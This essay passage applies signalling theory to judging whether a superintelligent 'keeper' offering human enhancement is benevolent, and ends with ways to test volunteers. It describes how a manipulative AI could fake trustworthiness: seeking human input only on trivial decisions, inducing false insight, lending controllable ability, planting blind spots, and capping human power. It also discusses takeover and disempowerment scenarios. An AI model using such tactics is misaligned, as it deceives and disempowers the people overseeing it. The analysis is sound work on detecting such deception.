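Only a benevolent keeper gains more than it loses by providing real uplift, so people who see a keeper provide it can conclude that the keeper is not manipulative. If either kind of keeper can produce a convincing fake at a cost of 1, people can't draw that conclusion. A benevolent keeper may well provide real uplift anyway because it cares about the result, but people who can't tell real uplift from fake would see the same programme in both cases.

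The last row is easier to overlook because the uplift is real but still proves nothing. Trust could be worth 100 to a manipulative keeper if people still held one thing it badly wanted, such as a veto over new hardware. Timing would then matter a lot, because if people gave up the veto after the first stage of the programme, the keeper would gain the 100 after providing only some memory drugs.

A manipulative keeper might also benefit from making people cleverer, as a farmer benefits from breeding clever sheepdogs. Spence notes that education can raise productivity and still work as a signal, but if its benefits are too large relative to its cost, everyone will get it and it may stop being a signal. Suppose enhanced workers are worth 8 to the manipulative keeper. Its net cost of enhancing people then falls from 15 to 7, which is less than the 10 it gains from trust, so it will enhance people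 too.

Imperfect separation can still be useful. If one in ten manipulative keepers valued trust at more than 15, then out of 20 benevolent and 80 manipulative keepers, all 20 benevolent ones and 8 manipulative ones would provide real uplift. By the arithmetic of the previous section, real uplift would raise someone's confidence that the keeper is benevolent from 20% to 71%.

### Why the cost need not be a waste

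A sacrifice can be informative without being wasteful, and a wasteful one doesn't necessarily show good intentions. Suppose a keeper destroys some of its own computers, which it values at 5, to show goodwill. If trust is worth 10 to honest and manipulative keepers alike, either kind would do this, so people learn nothing. Now suppose the computers are worth 20, and trust is worth 100 to a manipulative keeper but still 10 to an honest one. Only a manipulative keeper would destroy them to win trust, so this larger sacrifice would be evidence of manipulation.

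The assumption owes a lot to biology. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that extravagant displays are reliable because they are a burden, an idea that became known as the handicap principle. A peacock that has survived with an enormous tail must be strong, so a peahen can trust the tail. Many biologists doubted that this could work until Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990. In the model, males choose how much to advertise, and better males advertise more because the same increase in advertising harms a worse male more. This is very close to Spence's condition.

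Many readers concluded that honest animals must lose something by signalling. Later models, several by Szabolcs Számadó and colleagues, showed that this does not follow. An honest sender may lose nothing, or even benefit, as long as a cheat would lose by sending the same signal. In 2001 Michael Lachmann, Számadó and Carl Bergstrom constructed a version of Grafen's game in which honest senders lose nothing by signalling. They argued that to find out what keeps a signal honest, researchers should measure what an animal would lose by being dishonest. Human contracts often work this way. An honest builder loses almost nothing by signing one, while a builder who plans to run off with the deposit risks a lawsuit.

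The benevolent keeper's cost of 4 therefore adds nothing to the evidence. Enhancing people would separate the two kinds of keeper just as well if it cost the benevolent one nothing, or if it gave that keeper something it valued. People should ask what the same act would cost a keeper that was lying. They have no reason to be suspicious of generosity because it seems to come easily, or to demand that the keeper suffer.

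Spence reserves the word "signal" for things people can change about themselves, such as education, and uses "index" for things they can't, such as age or a past criminal record. In practice, many signals fall between the two. Rosenstock compares the gazelle, which leaps high when it sees a predator, which shows that it would be hard to catch, with the poisonous frog, whose bright colours warn predators off. A weak gazelle can't leap high, but harmless frogs do evolve the same colours. Rosenstock treats cost and difficulty of faking as two ways of looking at the same thing, since both discourage dishonest senders.

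A keeper's training by its developers and everything it has done since are indices of the keeper, because nothing it does now can alter those facts. But if it runs the archives, it may be able to alter the records of them. People should then give the records less weight than the facts themselves would deserve.

### Promises between rival states

Governments face a similar problem. A state preparing to attack will say it wants peace, just as a peaceful state will, and no court can hold either to its word. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their words credible. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break their word. For instance, a president who makes a threat on television can expect voters to punish a retreat.

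In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. The result about bluffing depends on treating the two kinds of signal as separate. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising troops combines them, since it costs money and makes victory more likely if war comes. In Slantchev's model, leaders can bluff.

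A keeper that builds clinics and trains surgeons is sinking costs. This probably does little to distinguish benevolent keepers from manipulative ones, because concrete and surgical equipment cost both the same. Tying its hands looks more promising. A keeper could hand over something that people would use against it only if it broke its promise, and an honest keeper would lose very little by doing so. But Fearon's leaders answer to an audience at home that can punish them. A keeper has no voters, so the penalty would have to come from some power that people held.

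*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds two more kinds of cost. Instalment costs fall due in the future whatever the other side does. When the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an instalment cost. The sender bears reducible costs at the start but can recover some of the loss by keeping its word. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds made a signal more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low.

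Much of the cost of uplift would come in instalments, because implants need maintenance and an uploaded mind needs computing power for as long as it runs. Quek warns that a sender may be able to stop paying some instalments, and may therefore need to bind itself to continue before anyone believes it will. If a keeper has paid for the first two years of a programme and can cancel the rest, people have seen it bear only the cost of those two years.

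The theory closest to the keeper's case concerns reassurance, in which a state tries to show that it is not a threat. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, finds that trustworthy states can reassure each other by making concessions that untrustworthy states would refuse to make, if the trustworthy states are more willing to take risks for cooperation. Kydd applies the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, who announced in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. These cuts would have hurt a government that planned to invade Western Europe much more than one that only wanted to be secure.

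Kydd's model gives a precise answer to how large such a concession should be. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) presents the model with numbers. Two states each choose whether to cooperate, without knowing whether the other is benign or hostile. A state gets 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if it cooperates while the other exploits it. A benign state gets 2 when both cooperate and 1 when it exploits the other, while a hostile state gets 1 when both cooperate and 2 when it exploits the other. The states play two rounds, and the first can be worth less than the second.

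Suppose each state thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is benign. Each expects benign states to cooperate in the first round and hostile ones not to, and will trust the other in the second round only if both cooperated in the first. With those payoffs, a state can expect the following totals over the two rounds:

| Value of the first round, as a share of the second | Benign state: cooperates first / does not | Hostile state: cooperates first / does not | What follows |
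|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.32 / 0.04 | 0.28 / 0.08 | Hostile states imitate benign ones |
| 0.5 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.20 | Only benign states cooperate |
| 0.8 | 0.08 / 0.16 | −0.08 / 0.32 | Benign states don't dare to cooperate |

In the middle row, a hostile state that cooperates in the first round can expect to lose 0.3 then and to gain 0.4 in the second round by exploiting a state that has come to trust it. If it refuses at once, it can expect 0.2 immediately and nothing later. Refusing is better by 0.1, so it refuses and reveals that it is hostile. When the first round is worth only 0.2, the hostile state would lose so little by cooperating that it pretends to be trustworthy.

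With 20% trust, cooperation separates honest senders from dishonest ones when the first round is worth between 0.4 and about 0.67 times as much as the second. With 10% trust, the range shrinks to between 0.2 and 0.25. Kydd's answer to theorists who think states must always assume the worst of each other is that a concession of the right size exists however suspicious they are. The more suspicious they are, the smaller it has to be.

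The first stage of the uplift programme resembles the top row of the table. A manipulative keeper would gladly hand out memory drugs to earn the trust it needs for something larger. The comparison is imperfect because a cooperating state is vulnerable to a rival of roughly equal strength, while a keeper has little to fear from 10,000 people with better memories. The concession a manipulative keeper would refuse therefore probably comes later in the programme, when volunteers start to understand the keeper's plans well enough to interfere.

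Yoder and Haynes also had people play the game in a laboratory. As the model predicts, benign players recognised each other best when the first round had intermediate stakes, but the effects were much smaller than predicted. Players remained quite uncertain even after the most credible signals, and benign pairs often failed to cooperate. Low initial trust also did more damage than the theory predicts.

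So people might remain suspicious of a keeper that had given them good evidence of goodwill, which would make the honest side of the separation condition harder to meet. If real uplift earned the benevolent keeper trust worth only 3 rather than 10, the signal would no longer be worth its cost of 4. The keeper would then enhance people only if it had other reasons to, such as wanting them to be able to correct it.

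### An AI that asks for human input

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply Spence's idea to AI. They compare setting an AI's goals to writing a contract with an employee. Neither can cover every situation, so the AI's goals will usually differ somewhat from what people want. When a human overrules the AI, the human's preferred action replaces the AI's, so the AI loses more the further its aims are from the human's. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore suggest that an AI's willingness to seek human input might signal that its aims match people's. They describe their ideas about highly strategic AI as speculative.

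Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also see that such an AI could cheat by asking for input where it already agrees with people or doesn't much mind losing, and going ahead without asking where its aims differ most from theirs. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions in a year, 980 about things like bus timetables and 20 about its own hardware and who may change its goals. If it consults people on all of the 980 and none of the 20, it has consulted them 98% of the time and given up nothing it cares about. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that counting the requests may not be enough, and that a better design would take into account what the requests are about.

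They don't discuss enhancing humans, but both parts of their argument apply to it. Uplift makes people better at noticing when they should overrule the keeper, which should be a greater disadvantage to a manipulative keeper than to a benevolent one. However, a manipulative keeper could choose which abilities to improve. It could give people perfect pitch, ten languages and a flawless memory for faces, but leave them no better at reading its code or noticing when it was misleading them. The number of volunteers and their scores on intelligence tests would then be about as informative as the 98%. People would learn more by checking whether the volunteers could now do anything a manipulative keeper would want to prevent.

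Understanding is also not enough without the power to act on it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a model by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, which distinguishes the right to make a decision from the ability to get one's way in practice. Unenhanced people with a legal veto over the keeper's plans have that right but may not understand the plans well enough to use it, while enhanced people without a veto may understand the plans perfectly and be unable to do anything about them. If the keeper can ignore whatever they tell it, it gives up nothing by asking for their opinion, and its request is cheap talk.

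### Why a mistaken keeper passes the test

A keeper acts based on the costs it expects. A mistaken keeper has no hidden aims to protect, and it presumably expects people to agree with it once they are clever enough to follow its reasoning. So in the illustrative case, it would expect a cost of about 4, the same as the benevolent keeper.

Real uplift can therefore be good evidence that a keeper is sincere without being any evidence that it is right. A doctor who takes the same pills as the patients clearly believes in them, but the pills may still be useless. Spence notes that a characteristic can work as a signal for some jobs but not others, because its cost may be related to one ability but not another. The cost of uplift depends much more on whether a keeper has aims to conceal than on whether it understands what makes a human life go well.

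Trust requires both good intentions and competence. Rosenstock quotes the philosopher Karen Jones's account, on which someone is trustworthy in some area if they are competent in it and would treat the fact that another person was counting on them as a compelling reason to act accordingly. A mistaken keeper does care that people are counting on it, but it lacks the competence, and no sacrifice can make it competent.

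A sincere keeper with a wrong idea of people's good is a partial exception. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield count an AI as misaligned whenever its goals differ from what people really want, even if the difference is accidental. On their argument, this keeper would also lose something, by its own standards, if people overruled it. Suppose it foresaw that enhanced volunteers would reject its idea of happiness. If it was certain it was right, it might refuse to enhance them, for much the same reason as a manipulative keeper would. If it was unsure, it might want their judgement, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect of an AI that has to work out from evidence what people want.

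Real uplift would then rule out mistaken keepers that foresee disagreement and are unwilling to give way, but not a keeper that never expected people to disagree. The keeper that confuses calm with happiness could sincerely offer its implants and ask the volunteers afterwards whether they were satisfied, and volunteers who could no longer feel grief or anger might well say they were.

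## What enhancing humans would cost a superintelligence

Real uplift can separate benevolent keepers from manipulative ones only if a manipulative keeper would lose more by it than it gains from being trusted. The loss of 15 in the earlier example was invented. In practice, a keeper has to invent the technology, apply it to people, and supply the matter and energy that larger minds run on. It may also lose some of its control if people become able to resist it. Few writers have separated these losses, but several have argued about one or another, mostly while discussing whether AIs that took power would let humans live.

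### Technology

A superintelligence would find the technology the easiest part of uplift, though human scientists would probably find it the hardest. It would do the research once and could then reuse the design for everyone. Nesov argues that the main resources an AI with mature technology uses are matter and computing power, and that invention and good infrastructure require very little extra of either. If such an AI decides to look after people at all, it has no reason to do so badly, because the machinery for doing it well would use only a fraction of the resources it has set aside for them.

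Running the treatments would also take little energy. A human body uses about 100 watts, so 8 billion people use about 800 gigawatts. If everyone had an implant that used as much power as their body, the implants would need roughly two parts in a thousand trillion of the Sun's output.

A keeper that has recently taken charge might still have research to do. Some of it could be slow even for a superintelligence, because learning what a drug does to a brain over ten years takes about ten years, unless a simulation is good enough to replace the trial. But the research, like building clinics, would take about the same time and resources for either kind of keeper.

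An offer of technique alone is therefore weak evidence of the keeper's motives, however much good the technique might do, because a manipulative keeper could use it to earn people's trust while giving up almost nothing. People would learn more if the keeper taught them how the treatments worked, so that they could make and alter them without its help, because the keeper would then lose control.

### The resources that larger minds need

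Nesov argues that in the long run only three things constrain a superintelligence: the amount of matter available, the speed of light, and the accelerating expansion of the universe, which carries distant galaxies out of reach. A given amount of matter can do only so much computing. If people receive little matter, their minds will stop growing before they match the strongest AIs, however good the technology is.

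Nesov calls this outcome permanent disempowerment. People might become far cleverer than anyone alive today and still never catch up. They would also run out of resources sooner when usable matter and energy become scarce everywhere in the very distant future. In the discussion below the essay, Nesov gives a 20% chance of human extinction and perhaps a 2% chance that humanity gets a significant part of the reachable universe, and assigns most of the remaining probability to permanent disempowerment.

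Preventing this seems to require only a tiny share of what a superintelligence could eventually own. Nesov's figure of about 4 billion reachable galaxies comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a study of how a civilisation might spread between galaxies. By that figure, giving people a whole galaxy would use one part in 4 billion. The figure assumes that probes leave at 99% of the speed of light. At 50%, they could reach only 116 million galaxies, so the share would be one part in 116 million. No technology could extend the range very far, because even a signal sent at the speed of light could reach less than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can now see, according to *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021).

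Enlarging human minds could take substantial resources, but minds of present human size would need far less than a galaxy. *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, reports an estimate that the reachable universe could support at least 10^58 simulated human lives. One such life for everyone now alive would use about one part in 10^48 of that capacity. A superintelligence that uploaded everyone without enlarging their minds would use almost none of the available resources, so uploading people isn't in itself a sign of generosity.

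A rough calculation, which none of these writers makes, suggests that even growth might take only a small share of a superintelligence's resources. The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars, so giving eight billion people one each would take about 3% of a galaxy that size, or less than one part in 100 billion of everything within reach. A star is a sensible unit because, as Nesov notes, a mind spread over several stars would lose time waiting for signals to travel between them. If the superintelligence's own fastest minds were each confined to one star for the same reason, a person with a star could think on roughly the same scale as any one of them.

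This is more hopeful than Nesov's conclusion, but it compares one person with one AI mind. The keeper would have more than 100 billion stars for every star humans had, and the human population might grow until each person had only a small share. People might be able to understand the keeper but have no chance of overruling it.

People might be able to check the keeper's reasoning with fewer resources than it has, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Someone who has given up on a puzzle, for example, may recognise the solution at once. But parity also requires the ability to oppose the keeper, and that depends heavily on people's share of the resources.

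All of these shares assume that the keeper has billions of years to spread. A keeper that has just taken charge has one solar system. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that self-multiplying machines could take the planet Mercury apart in about 31 years and turn it into a swarm of collectors around the Sun. One per cent of the Sun's output, divided among 8 billion people, would give each of them nearly five trillion times the power a human body uses. That would be one per cent of the keeper's energy at the time, 40 million times as large a share as one galaxy in 4 billion. The nearer gift is much better evidence of goodwill, because the keeper would give up energy it could use now and people could see whether the gift had arrived, while a promised galaxy might take millions of years to deliver.

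### Whether an AI would make a cheap gift

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not give something up just because it would hardly notice the loss. If an AI surrounded the Sun with collectors, leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would reduce the energy it could collect by about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. The same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who would like it, though he could if he wanted to. Yudkowsky's point is that whether Arnault gives the money away depends mostly on whether he wants to, and very little on how rich he is. On the same scale, giving people one galaxy out of 4 billion would be like Arnault giving away about $42.

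Yudkowsky also rejects the reply that people could trade for the sunlight they need. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but this result assumes that both countries continue to exist. It does not show that the weaker party's work is worth more than the land or sunlight it lives on. Europeans who reached the Americas often found it more profitable to take land than to trade with the people living there.

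The argument applies to AIs that have no fondness for people, and Yudkowsky says he means it to refute only the claim that such AIs would be safe because the solar system is so large. Other writers expect AIs to be a little fond of people. Nesov thinks AIs might end up with about as much concern for humanity as humans would have for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, either from training on human writing or from partly successful attempts to give them good values. Most people would not want the octopuses to die out if saving them was safe and took almost no resources.

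Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, quantifies this view in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which considers what would happen to people if AIs seized power against their developers' intentions. Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans physically alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of their eventual resources. Keeping people alive only as uploads might use a trillionth. He thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have some small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared about them or because someone else who did would trade with the AIs.

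Greenblatt puts the chance that this motive exists and is sufficient at about 70%. It might not be sufficient if the AIs were so impatient that a month's delay mattered a lot to them, or if they were competing with rivals that made no such allowance for people. They might also never act on it, as human organisations rarely act on very small priorities unrelated to their main work.

One reader of Greenblatt's notes objects that someone who cares slightly about a thing won't necessarily give it a small share of their resources. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than putting 1% of the budget into apples. A galaxy is a billionth of what the AI could have, but it contains at least 100 billion stars, and an AI that compared people with what it could do with those stars might choose the stars every time. Greenblatt replies that the relevant kind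 of caring is a willingness to give up a small share of one's resources, however many one has, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. The human example shows that a mind can have preferences like this, but it is much weaker evidence that AIs will have them.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that things would turn out well for humans even if an AI cared about them slightly. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI's other preferences would distort a small preference for helping people. Conservationists who love nature might still remove its parasites if they could. An AI might similarly preserve people but edit them to suit its tastes, or let them grow but steer them towards something they would have hated. It might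 also upload them to a small cluster of computers, where the first to master the system would rule the others for as long as the stars lasted. They offer these as examples of how caring can go wrong and don't predict any one of them.

This dispute affects how much a small gift of resources should reassure people. If Yudkowsky is right that indifferent AIs give nothing away, then a dominant keeper that gives people even a thousandth of the Sun's output probably either cares about them or wants something from them. If Greenblatt is right, AIs that care slightly about people are fairly common, and a small gift may come from a keeper that would never make a larger one. When the keeper still needs people's consent, a small gift is poor evidence on both views, because even an indifferent AI would spend the equivalent of $77 to remove a human veto.

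### What smarter people could do to a keeper

A dominant superintelligence has little to fear from people who volunteer for better memories but still can't understand its plans. Its lead also comes from more than intelligence. Nesov points out that AIs can think faster than biological humans, learn many things in parallel and merge the results into one mind, and copy themselves easily. Volunteers who matched the superintelligence's insight but lacked these abilities would soon fall behind again.

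Moderately enhanced people could still be dangerous to a superintelligence that kept them, because of what they might build. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from the same supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might solve the alignment problem. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who felt sure they had found the secret of making gold but had no reliable way to tell whether they had. Enhanced researchers might notice when they were making excuses for a favourite theory. They would still make plenty of mistakes, but they might stop being systematically overconfident, so the designs they expected to work usually would.

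These researchers would not need to become superintelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares think they would be much easier to trust than an AI, because they would have the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else. They admit that such a group might try to seize power. They recommend enhancing people slowly, choosing candidates who are already visibly altruistic, and building a well-designed institution around them. They are very uncertain whether the plan would work in practice.

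They propose it for a world that has stopped developing advanced AI, since the researchers might need decades. People under a keeper would be in a much worse position, but the argument still suggests two things a manipulative keeper might fear. People who understood how to build a trustworthy AI would probably be better at recognising an untrustworthy one, so they might work out the keeper's real aims. They might also build a second superintelligence that was on their side, so they would not have to match the keeper themselves. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares asks of an AI with the upper hand, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" He also mentions the danger that people would create other AIs.

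This puts the dangerous level of uplift below parity, but only for people who have computers, laboratories and plenty of time outside the keeper's supervision. The keeper in the staged programme owns the computers and could watch every experiment, so it could let the volunteers become as brilliant as von Neumann and still stop them as soon as they began to build a rival. If they came close to parity and had power stations, factories and communications that it could neither monitor nor switch off, it might lose everything it was trying to achieve. A manipulative keeper would therefore be most reluctant to grant independence, and it can withhold that while being generous with everything else.

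Distance alone would eventually give settlers some independence from the keeper. Ord estimates that in about 150 billion years the expansion of space will have cut neighbouring groups of galaxies off from each other. A keeper based here could then no longer interfere with people who had settled in another group. But this is much too late to reassure anyone, and the keeper could send its own machines along with the settlers.

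The table compares three packages that a keeper might deliver. Its illustrative figures start from a 20% chance that the keeper is benevolent, a 60% chance that it is manipulative, and a 20% chance that it is slightly caring, meaning that it wants people to do well for their own sake but ranks this far below its other aims.

| What the keeper delivers (illustrative) | Benevolent keeper does this | Slightly caring keeper does this | Manipulative keeper does this | Chance it is benevolent | Chance it is slightly caring |
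|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique alone | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 22% | 22% |
| Technique and resources | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 33% | 27% |
| Technique, resources and independence | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 79% | 5% |

Offering technique alone provides little evidence of a keeper's intentions. Offering resources makes a manipulative keeper less likely, but does little to distinguish a benevolent keeper from one that cares only slightly, because even a slightly caring keeper can easily spare them. Independence provides most of the evidence for benevolence, even though the table assumes that only three in ten benevolent keepers would grant it.

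### Generous uplift with a cap

A keeper that cared only slightly about people could still be very generous by human standards. If it devoted one billionth of the reachable universe to them, they would get about four galaxies, or roughly 130 stars for each person now alive. It could offer real enhancements, leave people's values alone, and tell the truth about all of this, yet it might still make sure that they never gained the power to interfere with its other projects.

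Nesov suggests that the keeper could make humanity harmless, perhaps by giving people no direct access to the physical world, so that looking after them never took more resources than it had set aside. This wouldn't require any sinister change to their minds, and they could think about resisting as much as they liked. They would be far more comfortable than before but, on Sparrow's view of freedom, just as dominated.

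The level at which a keeper caps uplift is evidence of its reasons. If it stops everyone at the level of a gifted human and claims that it lacks the resources to go further, people should be suspicious, at least once it has begun to spread beyond the solar system. Giving every person a star would take less than one part in 100 billion of the resources it could reach. A keeper that refuses this either cares too little about people to give up even that share or is worried about something other than resources, most likely its control.

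A benevolent keeper might also cap enhancement, because the first people to gain great powers could use them against everyone else. That danger is a reason to go slowly, but it lessens as people develop ways of restraining one another. A benevolent keeper should therefore be able to say what would have to change before it raised the cap, and to let people help make that change. A keeper that cares only slightly about people has no reason to raise the cap if doing so would put its main aims at risk.

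A keeper that announces a permanent cap is at least admitting something unwelcome. A manipulative keeper that wanted people's trust would be more likely to promise them parity and then find reasons to postpone it. Suppose people think their keeper is equally likely to be benevolent or slightly caring, and it has told them the cap is temporary. Suppose also that a benevolent keeper would have a good reason to postpone the next increase 50% of the time, while a slightly caring one would find an excuse 95% of the time. After three postponements with unrelated explanations, the chance that the keeper is benevolent falls from 50% to about 13%. If all three have the same explanation, such as a genuinely hard safety problem, they are much weaker evidence, and people would learn more by investigating that problem than by counting delays.

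## Checking that the enhancement is real

A manipulative superintelligence would find it far easier to fake an enhancement convincingly than to provide a real one, and both would earn it the same trust. It would therefore have a strong reason to try faking it first, so people need a way to tell a real enhancement from a fake.

### What hollow uplift could look like

A keeper could give volunteers a feeling of insight without improving their abilities. An implant might trigger the sudden certainty that normally comes with solving a problem, whether or not the volunteer had solved anything. These volunteers would say that everything had become clear, but they would do no better than before on problems whose answers someone else could check.

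The keeper could also lend the volunteers ability through a link to its own computers. They would seem to solve very hard problems, but the keeper would be solving them and passing on the ideas, which might feel like the volunteers' own. The ability would vanish when the link was cut, and while the link was open the keeper could steer their thinking by leaving an idea out. This enhancement would be hollow because the keeper controls it, not because it depends on a device. Glasses really do improve people's sight, and an optician can't switch them off from a distance or choose what the wearer sees.

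The fake enhancement most useful to a manipulative superintelligence would give volunteers real ability with a blind spot. They would be brilliant at almost everything, even when disconnected from the superintelligence, but would miss flaws in its plans. They would pass nearly every test, and could then vouch for the superintelligence as recognized geniuses. Testers could detect the blind spot only by comparing how well the volunteers judged the superintelligence with how well they judged everyone else.

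No single source covers all of these possibilities. Experiments offer some evidence about false insight and borrowed ability, but there is little direct evidence about deliberately created blind spots.

### Why the volunteers can't settle it themselves

The easiest check is to ask volunteers whether they have become cleverer. They would probably judge partly by how often things suddenly made sense to them, which is a reasonable guide in ordinary life. *The Aha! Glow* explains that solutions reached with an "aha" are more likely to be correct than those reached step by step.

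But the feeling can also make an unrelated idea seem truer. In *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2022), people saw statements about life with the last word scrambled, such as "Free will is a powerful oinliusl" (illusion). They had 15 seconds to unscramble the word, then saw the whole sentence, rated its truth from 1 to 12, and reported whether they'd had an aha moment. Solving the puzzle gave them no evidence about whether the statement was true. Yet in the first of two samples of 1,500 people, statements scored 7.21 on average when the puzzle had produced an aha moment and 6.35 when it hadn't. In the second sample, the averages were 7.34 and 6.52.

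The researchers couldn't assign aha moments at random, so something else about those puzzles might explain the difference. Their follow-up experiment is stronger because they recruited 1,564 people and randomly assigned who had to wait ten seconds between solving the puzzle and rating the statement. The average rating was 6.94 without the wait and 5.98 with it, about the same as when people rated statements before seeing any puzzle.

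The effect is therefore small and very brief. An implant would not have these limits, since it could produce the feeling at full strength whenever a volunteer considered something the keeper had said. Laukkonen and colleagues mention the philosopher Rob Sips, who described an "accelerating stream" of aha moments during psychosis that wrecked his view of the world. According to *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, false insights feel weaker than true ones, so an attentive person might sometimes catch them. A keeper that controlled the strength of the feeling could presumably remove that clue.

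Volunteers would also expect to become cleverer, and expectation alone can change how people rate themselves. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments, with 369 and 100 people, that led participants to believe a nonexistent AI was helping them with word puzzles. Those who believed in the help expected to do better, and they still thought so after using the supposed AI. In *Evidence for Cognitive Placebo and Nocebo Effects in Healthy Individuals* (Turi, Bjørkedal and colleagues, 2018), sham brain stimulation similarly raised both how well people expected to do and how well they thought they had done.

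Working harder could be mistaken for thinking better. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 healthy adults three prescription "smart drugs" and a placebo, each at least a week apart. They had to choose the most valuable set of items that a knapsack could carry, a task that resembles many everyday planning problems and is hard to solve without a system. On two of the drugs, methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine, people moved items in and out six or seven more times per problem. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones on placebo.

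The extra effort did not help. People found the best solution about as often as before, the average value of their knapsacks fell slightly, and each move added less value. Their first attempts became more random. People whose moves were better than average on placebo tended to be worse than average on each drug, so the most capable volunteers may have the most to lose from a treatment like this. Someone who noticed only their own energy and persistence could easily conclude that the pills were working.

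### How people misjudge help from AI

People often misjudge real help too. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run in early 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In the trial, 16 experienced software developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%.

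The slowdown found in the first trial is out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported a newer experiment in which ten of the original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both results are consistent with no effect, but METR thinks the true gains are larger, because the keenest users refused to take part or held back the tasks for which they most wanted AI. The first trial is still relevant here because the developers' beliefs about how AI had changed their working time differed from the measured effect by about 40 percentage points.

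The size of that gap with current tools is unknown. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower figures, between 1.4 and 2 times, for the change in the value of their work. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two measures. METR could examine the public work of two of them and concluded that both were overstating their gains.

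Experience doesn't necessarily correct the error. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,691 people, using simple tasks such as arithmetic and short summaries. One group predicted that AI would save them 55.7 seconds per task, but the people who did the tasks saved only 7.5. The predictions of how long the tasks would take were fairly accurate for working alone and badly wrong for working with AI. In another experiment, people who had just done two tasks with AI were more mistaken about the time it saved than people who had worked alone. They also chose AI for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone.

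The closest parallel to borrowed ability is *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), in which 246 people used ChatGPT to help them answer 20 logic questions from a law school entrance test. They averaged 13 correct answers, compared with 9.5 in a large earlier sample without AI, but on average they thought they had got 16.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, so most of the improvement probably came from ChatGPT. People who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes the later published version, which had two experiments and about 500 people. The overconfidence persisted even though the researchers promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment.

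A volunteer's opinion of their own mind is a poor measurement even when nobody is trying to distort it, and a keeper might try to. Testers can't correct for this by marking down every claim by a fixed amount, because people sometimes underrate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test worth six points, and every group scored between half a point and one point higher than it had predicted. Whether they had practised with AI made no significant difference.

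### Testing the volunteers

People who want to know whether the enhancement is real should test what enhanced volunteers can do. A reasonable test would use new problems written by unenhanced people whom the superintelligence can't reach, a comparison group of unenhanced people, and a room with no connection to the superintelligence.

The setters need problems they can't solve but whose answers they can mark. They can often get these by working backwards. Someone can write a message and then encipher it, or take a long computer program that works and hide an error in it. With the knapsack task, anyone can see which of two answers is better without knowing the best one. The problems should be long and varied, because Bowman and colleagues could not predict a drug's effect on someone's knapsack solutions from its effects on standard short tests, such as working memory and reaction time tests.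 So a large gain on memory tests would not show that a volunteer had become better at judging plans.

Testers should randomly choose which applicants receive uplift first and use the rest as the comparison group. If they compared applicants with people who hadn't applied, the applicants might have been cleverer to begin with. Where possible, the comparison group should receive a sham treatment that they can't tell from the real one. *Placebo- and Nocebo-Effects in Cognitive Neuroenhancement* describes several studies in which belief in an enhancement improved people's actual scores. In one of them, students did better on a knowledge test because they thought the answers were being flashed at them too quickly to see. Testers could easily provide a sham pill, but not a convincing sham upload.

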